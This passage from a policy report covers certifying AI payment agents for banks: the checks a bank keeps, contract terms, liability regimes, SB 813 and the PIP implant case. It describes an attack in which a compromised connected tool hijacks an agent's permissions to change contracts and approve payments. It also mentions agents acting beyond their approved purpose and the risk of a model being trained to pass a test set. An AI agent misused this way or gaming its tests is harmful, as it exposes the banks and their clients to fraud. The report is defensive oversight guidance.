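The certifier cannot do the checks that depend on how the bank uses the agent. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries describe an imaginary company much like the bank. The company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The attack would have worked even if the developer had excellent controls.

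The bank should therefore keep these checks:

- *Permissions.* The bank should list everything the agent can read, change or send, and remove whatever it does not need. A tester should then use the agent's account to try to release a payment or change a supplier's bank details.
- *Data.* The bank should find out which client information the agent can reach, where it goes, how long the developer keeps it and whether the developer trains models on it.
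- *Integration.* The bank should test the agent inside a copy of its own payment system, with its own kinds of invoice and some forgeries. The test should include every tool that other companies supply, since the certifier may have examined the agent without them.
- *Monitoring.* The bank should keep records that the agent cannot alter, and decide for itself which payments need human approval. It can slip a few fake invoices into the queue to see whether employees are still reading them.
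- *Exit plan.* The bank should practise switching the agent off on an ordinary working day, cancelling its access and processing invoices another way. US bank examiners have already asked lenders whether they have "kill switches" and contingency plans, according to sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

The six agencies go further and advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that prepares payments for an employee to release might meet that condition, but one that releases large payments by itself would not, even if its developer is certified.

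Most of these checks are fairly cheap, and the certificate hardly changes the chance that they will find something. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the bank has given the agent a dangerous permission, and a $5,000 review would find it half the time. With $2 million at stake, the review is worth $100,000. The certificate doesn't change that figure, because the certifier has never seen the bank's settings.

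### What to ask for in the contract

Some of these checks require the developer's cooperation, which the bank should secure before it signs. Ordinary reviews of suppliers may miss AI risks because an existing supplier can add an agent or change the underlying model without changing the contract, as National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) points out. The bank should ask for:

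- the full audit report, including its limitations, and each later report;
- a written list of what the agent may do and when it must stop and ask a person, in terms the bank can test;
- notice of changes to the model, its tools or the developer's subcontractors, early enough for the bank to test the new version before using it;
- prompt notice of serious incidents and of any suspension or loss of the certificate, with access to the records the bank needs to investigate;
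- the right to conduct its own audit, alone or with other customers, and to ask for a certificate with a wider scope, two rights that Pinsent Masons found in an earlier draft of the EBA's guidelines;
- limits on how the developer may use the bank's data, and a duty to return or delete it when the contract ends;
- compensation in proportion to what the bank could lose, with insurance to support it, since any claim against the certifier would depend on the scheme and the law;
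- the right to leave without a penalty if the developer loses its certificate or refuses to fix a serious fault.

A small bank may not get all of this from a frontier developer. The Federal Reserve and other regulators suggest that banks with little bargaining power negotiate as a group, add their own controls or choose another supplier. The bank could also accept the developer's standard contract but limit its potential losses by giving the agent fewer permissions.

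### When to check again

The bank should decide in advance which events will lead to a new check, because a busy team can easily put one off. It should check again when:

- the developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools;
- the bank gives the agent a new task, wider access or a higher payment limit;
- the certificate expires or shrinks in scope, or the certifier loses its official approval;
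- the developer has a serious incident, or a similar fault appears in another product that the same certifier passed;
- researchers find a flaw in a test that the certifier used, or criminals find a new way to trick agents;
- the agent does something outside its approved purpose, even if no harm results.

According to Mayer Brown, the OCC suggests that a bank may treat an AI agent's unauthorized action as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. An agent that pays a genuine invoice without permission has shown that it can make unauthorized payments.

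Even one update can change the decision about the $50,000 test. In the earlier example, each update had a 3% chance of introducing a serious fault. One such update would raise the probability of a deficiency from 3.4% to 6.3%, above the 4.2% break-even point, so the test that the bank had sensibly dropped would be worth running.

A full test after every update would be expensive, so the bank could instead test each new version on the same set of real and forged invoices. If each run costs $500 and finds only a tenth of new faults, it is still worth $6,000. The bank should add new kinds of forgery as it encounters them, and keep the set from the developer so that nobody can train the model to pass.

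## Designing a certificate and assigning liability for its failures

A government that sets up a certification scheme decides how much information the certificate includes, who examines the developer, and who pays if the examiner misses a fault. Those decisions affect what a bank can learn from the certificate and whether anyone still has a reason to look for faults.

### A pass mark, grades or published findings

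A pass mark is easy for a busy purchasing team to use, but it misrepresents how much agents differ. Suppose a standard allows an agent to accept at most 2% of forged emails. An agent that accepts 1.9% passes and one that accepts 2.1% fails, although a test with 1,000 emails cannot reliably tell them apart. An agent that accepts only 0.1% gets the same certificate as the one that accepts 1.9%, so its developer gets no credit for the extra work.

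Grades reward improvement at several levels, but the evidence that they work is mixed. In 1998 Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grades for restaurants to display. Jin and Leslie (2003) estimated that the grades cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) used more data and found no such benefit. A large salmonella outbreak had raised illness in southern California before the grades appeared, so admissions would probably have fallen anyway. Ho had reported in 2012 that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, which left diners little to compare.

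Expert readers learn the most from published findings, but publication can expose trade secrets or help attackers. Illinois's legislature passed a compromise, SB 315, in 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Large frontier developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor's report would have to describe any material departures from the law, the reasons for them, the audit's methods and the auditors' conflicts of interest. State officials could read the report, and the developer would publish a high-level summary.

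Anthropic's proposed framework, which the committee also describes, would go further. Evaluators would publish their own review of a developer's risk report, stating whether they disagreed with its main claims and whether the developer had redacted too much. The bank would learn more from that review than from a summary the developer publishes about itself.

A scheme can combine these forms. It could set a pass mark for basic requirements, give customers the test scores with their margins of error, and send the full report to the regulator.

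### Who selects and pays the certifier

Random assignment, central payment and back-checks together made Gujarat's auditors more honest. An AI regulator would find random assignment harder because few organisations can examine a frontier developer. A lottery might assign specialists in biological weapons to test an AI agent that makes payments. The regulator could instead choose at random from a shortlist of certifiers with the right skills, and let the developer object only to a conflict of interest.

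Developers can pay for certification without controlling the certifier. Anthropic's framework suggests government funding or a pooled fund. If every frontier developer paid into the pool in proportion to its revenue, and the regulator set the fees, a developer could not punish a strict certifier by withholding next year's contract. Customers could also pay, though some would rely on the certificate without contributing.

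If developers keep the right to choose their certifier, the scheme can at least require them to explain why they replace one. American listed companies must announce when they replace their financial auditor and disclose recent disagreements with it. Under a similar rule for AI, the bank would learn that a developer had dismissed its certifier after an argument about safety. The developer might still choose a lenient certifier at the start and never need to replace it.

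### How long a certificate lasts and what ends it

A fixed expiry date is simple, but it doesn't account for changes to the model soon after the examination. The first version of California's SB 813 would have made each certifier specify which updates required a new certificate, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). For the bank's agent, a certifier might require a full examination if the developer lets the agent release payments, and a shorter retest if the developer replaces the underlying model. A certifier that competes for clients has a reason to make these rules lenient, so they should require the regulator's approval.

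That version also limited the state's approval of a certifier to three years. The attorney general could revoke it sooner if the certifier systematically ignored its own plan, lost its independence, used obsolete methods or certified a product that caused significant harm. A coalition of advocacy groups objected to the qualifying words. A certifier could apparently have kept its approval after several failures that were not "systematic", or after repeated harm that was not "significant".

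If certifiers lost their authority to certify after any serious accident, one that examines fifty products would be more likely to lose it than one that examines two, even if it were more careful. Certifiers would also have a reason to play down accidents. The scheme could instead require a different examiner to recheck the product and the certifier's work on it after an accident.

A certifier should be able to suspend a certificate quickly and reinstate it later. If it can only do nothing or withdraw the certificate permanently, it will hesitate to act when banks and hospitals depend on the AI agent. A suspension could stop new sales while existing customers limit what the agent may do.

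### Whether buyers may treat the certificate as sufficient

Some rules, such as the FedRAMP presumption for American agencies, let a buyer rely on a certificate without checking further. This avoids repeated work, but it also protects an official who does no checks of their own. Buyers may keep relying on certificates even after such a rule is repealed, as bond funds did with credit ratings.

A designer can limit the presumption to questions the certifier examined. A banking rule might accept the certificate as evidence of how the developer guards its model's weights, but still require the bank to test the agent's permissions in its own payment system. The rule could also deny the presumption to a bank that knew of a fault or never opened the audit report.

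### Does a disclaimer of endorsement work?

California's disclaimer of endorsement will appear on a state website. A customer who sees the words "state-designated auditor" on a developer's sales page may never visit the state website. Experiments suggest that many people would misread the disclaimer even if they saw it.

Labels on American dietary supplements that make certain health claims must say that the Food and Drug Administration has not evaluated those claims. Kesselheim and colleagues reviewed research on these labels in 2015 and concluded that the labels do not reliably communicate this.

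Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, tested a disclaimer about a professional credential, which is closer to an AI certificate. Florida required dentists who advertised a credential in implant dentistry to add that official dental bodies did not recognise the organisation behind it. The researchers showed 317 people such an advertisement, with or without the disclaimer. The disclaimer confused many readers and led some to false conclusions about the dentist. The researchers also reviewed 18 earlier experiments. Disclaimers increased confusion in all 18, and were ineffective or harmful in the 15 that measured perceptions, attitudes or decisions. Other researchers should repeat Green and Armstrong's own experiment, because they ran it for a court case about the Florida rule.

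None of this research concerned AI. The German experiment on automated financial advisors cannot isolate the effect of warning people about a certificate's limits, because everyone who saw the TÜV certificate also saw the warning.

A better test would show professional buyers one of three versions of the same certificate. The first would have no disclaimer, the second would have a disclaimer that the state does not endorse the product, and the third would have a warning that nobody tested whether the agent can detect forged invoices. The researchers would count how many buyers asked for the audit report or ran their own test. The third version might prompt the most buyers to investigate because it shows them what to check.

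### Ball's proposal to protect certified developers

Developers may not volunteer for a strict examination unless they gain something from it, like protection from *tort* lawsuits. A tort is a wrong, such as carelessness, for which an injured person can sue even without a contract with the person responsible.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license several private certifiers. A developer could choose to have one of them audit its safety and security every year. In return, a certified developer would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to write forged invoices, the bank that paid them could not sue the developer for failing to prevent the fraud.

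The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from the developer's own use of a model. It also would not affect other laws, such as those on civil rights or consumer protection. Since it applies only to tort claims, the bank could presumably still claim any compensation the developer had promised in its contract.

Ball's main reason is that advanced AI resembles electricity or the telephone network. A fraud victim cannot usually sue the phone company for carrying the fraudster's call. Courts often ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and Ball argues that this test puts almost no limit on AI developers' liability, because people use intelligence in everything they do.

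Ball also doubts that lawsuits would reach the right company. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Ball expects that anyone harmed by such an agent would sue Anthropic, the easiest target, whatever its share of the blame. Judges and juries without expertise would then write the first safety standards, based on whichever cases reached them. The tort system is also expensive. He cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money it pays out, compared with 85% under the American compensation programme for vaccine injuries.

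The telephone network is an imperfect comparison because a phone company has little control over what callers say, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse some requests and can watch for suspicious use. Ball lists both among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility, and says a certifier would check whether the developer performs them. The proposal therefore depends on whether a certifier would require as much care as developers would take under the threat of a lawsuit.

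Immunity from liability could lead a certified developer to skip worthwhile precautions that its certifier does not require. Suppose a better fraud filter costs $600,000 a year and would prevent misuse that costs victims an average of $1 million a year. If courts would make the developer pay for that harm, installing the filter saves it a net $400,000 a year. If the developer is immune and its certifier does not require the filter, installing it only adds $600,000 a year to the developer's costs. Certifiers will often fail to require such precautions because criminals invent new methods faster than certifiers can revise their standards.

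Certifiers might also compete for clients by demanding less of them. Ball would let the government revoke a careless certifier's licence, which would remove the legal protection of all its clients. If one client's badly examined model caused a disaster, the others would lose their protection too, so developers would have a reason to avoid a lenient certifier. But the threat works only if officials are willing to carry it out, and revoking the licence of a certifier that had passed three of the largest developers would expose all three to lawsuits at once. Ball calls the mechanism blunt and expects the government to use it only for serious misconduct.

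Ball accepts that weaker protection could also work. The immunity could stop at a certain level of harm, such as $500 million of property damage. Alternatively, certified developers could receive a *rebuttable presumption*, meaning that a court assumes they took reasonable care until someone produces evidence that they did not. He expects some developers would then decline to take part. Others might still want the certificate to help their reputation, particularly if they sell to regulated companies such as banks.

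### How SB 813 lost its defence in court

Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813 and hoped to become one of the certifiers, though he wrote that the views in the proposal were his own. The bill's first version, in March 2025, went further than his proposal. Certification of an AI product by a private certifier approved by the attorney general would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The defence would have covered accidents as well as misuse, and protected companies that used the product as well as its developer, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

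The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. Ball had excluded self-driving cars and gross negligence from his proposal, so the example counts against the bill more than against his proposal.

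The committee also worried that a developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers once it had met the minimum requirements. A company using the product might do better not to examine it at all, since knowledge of a danger could help a victim prove intentional misconduct. A bank, for example, would be safer in court if it never tested its invoice agent. The committee added that certifiers competing for business would be tempted to lower their standards, and that the only penalty they faced was losing their approval to certify.

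Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of lawyers who represent injured people, argued that the defence was unnecessary because courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. It said a developer could cite the certifier's standards as evidence of care if they were good, but victims should not lose their claims because a certifier's standards were poor.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. The presumption applied only to developers, and evidence to the contrary could overcome it, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The change may have made less difference than it seemed to, because someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove a lack of care anyway.

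The bill stalled in 2025. In October, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said it would return with a different type of legal protection (Axios, *Bill spotlight*, 2025). The January 2026 version had no presumption. The Senate's floor analysis gives no reason for this. The 2025 objections are the most likely reason, but no published analysis confirms it. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, then complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives".

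In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded an amendment that made an audit relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit. Courts could already do nearly the same, according to the Consumer Attorneys. The Assembly passed the final bill by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the clause became law in September. California avoided the dangers of immunity but gave developers less reason to volunteer for an audit than immunity would have.

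### The PIP breast implants

When a certified manufacturer fails, its victims may turn to the certifier, as they did in the European case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. Roughly 300,000 women around the world received PIP's implants. The company claimed to use an approved medical silicone, but for years it filled many of the implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone.

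European law required a notified body to assess the implants, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German company. TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality-assurance system and examined the file that described the implants' design. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, later told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from TÜV.

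French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that the implants ruptured unusually often. PIP went into liquidation, and a French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013. Thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland because PIP had no money to compensate them.

One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received her implants in Germany in 2008. She claimed €40,000, arguing that the certifier would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what European law required of a certifier. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15), decided in February 2017, the EU court ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or inspect business records. But if it has evidence that a device may not comply with the rules, it must take all the steps necessary to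 fulfil its obligations. The court also held that the purpose of certifiers is to protect patients, but it left the conditions under which patients can claim damages from them to national law.

Courts in the two countries then reached different results. The German court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had any such evidence. In February 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court accepted that a certifier could in principle be liable under German tort law. It sent that case back to a lower court without finding TÜV Rheinland at fault.

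In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 and awarded about 1,700 women €3,000 each as a first payment. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018, after the ruling in *Schmitt*, and sent the case to the Paris court of appeal. In May 2021 the Paris court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

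The certifier's duty under European law was the same in both countries, so the outcome depended largely on whether it had missed a warning sign. Claimants in France pointed to PIP's purchases of approved gel, which they said were too small for the number of implants it made. An auditor would see this sign only by checking the purchase records, which *Schmitt* does not generally require, so a certifier could be better off not checking them. The EU's newer regulation on medical devices reduces this problem by requiring surprise audits at least once every five years, with tests of sample products.

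European conformity assessments for AI have a similar structure, since the notified body examines a quality system and technical documents. A dishonest developer could show the certifier a careful model and sell customers a cheaper one. The certifier could guard against this by recording a digital fingerprint of the model it tested and comparing it, without warning, with the model customers are using. This check is aimed at deliberate fraud like PIP's and would not help against a fault the developer had overlooked.

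### How liability changes each party's reason to check

Suppose 10% of developers are deficient and each deficient developer would cost its customers $20 million. A deeper examination would cost the certifier an extra $150,000, cut its false-pass rate from 80% to 30%, and prevent an expected loss of $1 million (10% × 50% × $20 million). The certifier has a direct financial reason to do the extra work only if it expects to bear at least 15% of customers' losses.

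American law often shields financial auditors from such claims. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that an auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client, but that outsiders can sue over careless misstatements if the auditor meant them to rely on the report. A bank should therefore ask the certifier to name it as an intended reader. Physically injured consumers may find it easier to sue. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court allowed a woman who slipped in new shoes to sue the magazine that had given the shoes its seal of approval.

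Liability might also lead certifiers to raise their fees, refuse sound developers, or certify only trivial facts. Ball recalls that uncertainty about lawsuits in the 1980s left many American businesses unable to get insurance. Holding certifiers liable for carelessness, but not for every mistake, would reduce these risks.

Making the developer liable gives it a reason to fix faults that the certifier's standard does not cover. But the more the bank can recover from someone else, the less it will check. In the earlier example, a $50,000 test was worth running if the chance of a deficiency exceeded 4.2%. If the bank could recover three-quarters of its $2 million loss, the threshold would rise to about 17%, and the bank would skip the test even for an uncertified developer. Courts or contracts can preserve some of the bank's incentive to check by leaving it with part of the loss, or by reducing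 its claim if it ignored a limitation stated in the report.

If the state promised to cover losses from bad certificates, the certificates would become guarantees, and customers might behave like the insured depositors who stopped caring whether their banks were sound. State officials would have more reason to supervise certifiers, but might also reject good products to avoid blame. Without any liability, as in the Madoff case, an agency has little financial reason to examine more carefully. A government could instead accept liability only where officials had ignored a specific warning about a certifier.

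### What insurance can and cannot add

Liability has little effect on a certifier that cannot pay. A certifier with $1 million in assets can pay only 5% of a $20 million loss, well below the 15% that would justify the deeper examination. The EU's AI Act therefore requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself.

Insurance makes it more likely that victims receive some money, but it improves examinations only if the insurer rewards careful work. In the example, the insurer would have to charge the certifier at least $150,000 less for coverage if it does the deeper examination, or make it pay a large enough share of each claim. The insurer would also need some way to tell which examinations were thorough.

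A liability policy can still leave much of the victims' losses uncovered. If ten banks each lose $2 million and the certifier's insurance pays at most $10 million, they recover at most half of their losses from it. PIP's liability insurance covered only harm that occurred in France. A woman treated in Germany challenged that limit, but in 2020 the EU Court of Justice found that the EU's general ban on discrimination by nationality did not apply to the limit. Insurers also commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the policyholder, so a developer's own policy may not compensate its customers if the developer commits fraud.

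### Signs that a scheme is failing

A low refusal rate is a warning sign, but to interpret it, outsiders need to know how many developers applied, how many withdrew, and which faults they had to fix before they passed. A certifier that refuses 1% of applicants may be doing excellent work if most applicants had to fix something serious. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations, an earlier draft of SB 813 would have required certifiers to report every year their combined results, the fixes they had ordered, and whether developers made them. The enacted law does not require this.

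The regulator could also measure the false-pass rate directly by asking a cooperative developer to submit products with hidden faults. If a certifier passed 6 of 20 such products, the best estimate would be 30%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The bank would still learn more from that rough estimate than from a refusal rate.

A second sign is that certified developers have as many incidents as uncertified ones. The regulator would need incident reports from both groups, under the same definition, and some measure of how much customers use each product. It should also compare each developer's record before and after certification, because careful developers may be the first to apply. Serious accidents are too rare to show quickly whether the groups differ. With 20 developers in each group, a scheme that halved each developer's annual risk of an accident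 from 10% to 5% would prevent about one accident a year, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Comparing smaller failures, such as unauthorised payments that an employee caught in time, would give an earlier answer. Certified developers may report more of these because they keep better records, so surprise tests of both groups would be a useful check.

A third sign is that certificates remain in force after serious incidents. A public register could show when each incident occurred, when the certifier learned of it, and whether it then retested, suspended or withdrew the certificate. A certifier can reasonably leave a certificate in force if the customer caused the incident or the developer has fixed the fault, but it should publish its reasons. The regulator should worry if certifiers regularly take months to decide, or if journalists and customers discover most of the faults.

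The last sign is that buyers stop asking for the report behind the certificate. Certifiers could count how many customers request it, and the regulator could compare that number with the developer's sales to businesses. Suppose 300 of a developer's 400 business customers asked for the report in the first year, but only 40 of 400 did in the third. Customers may have found a published summary sufficient, or they may have stopped checking. A survey could cover which tests they still run and whether they can name one limitation of the audit. Banking supervisors could also check purchasing files to see whether anyone had read the report before signing the contract.
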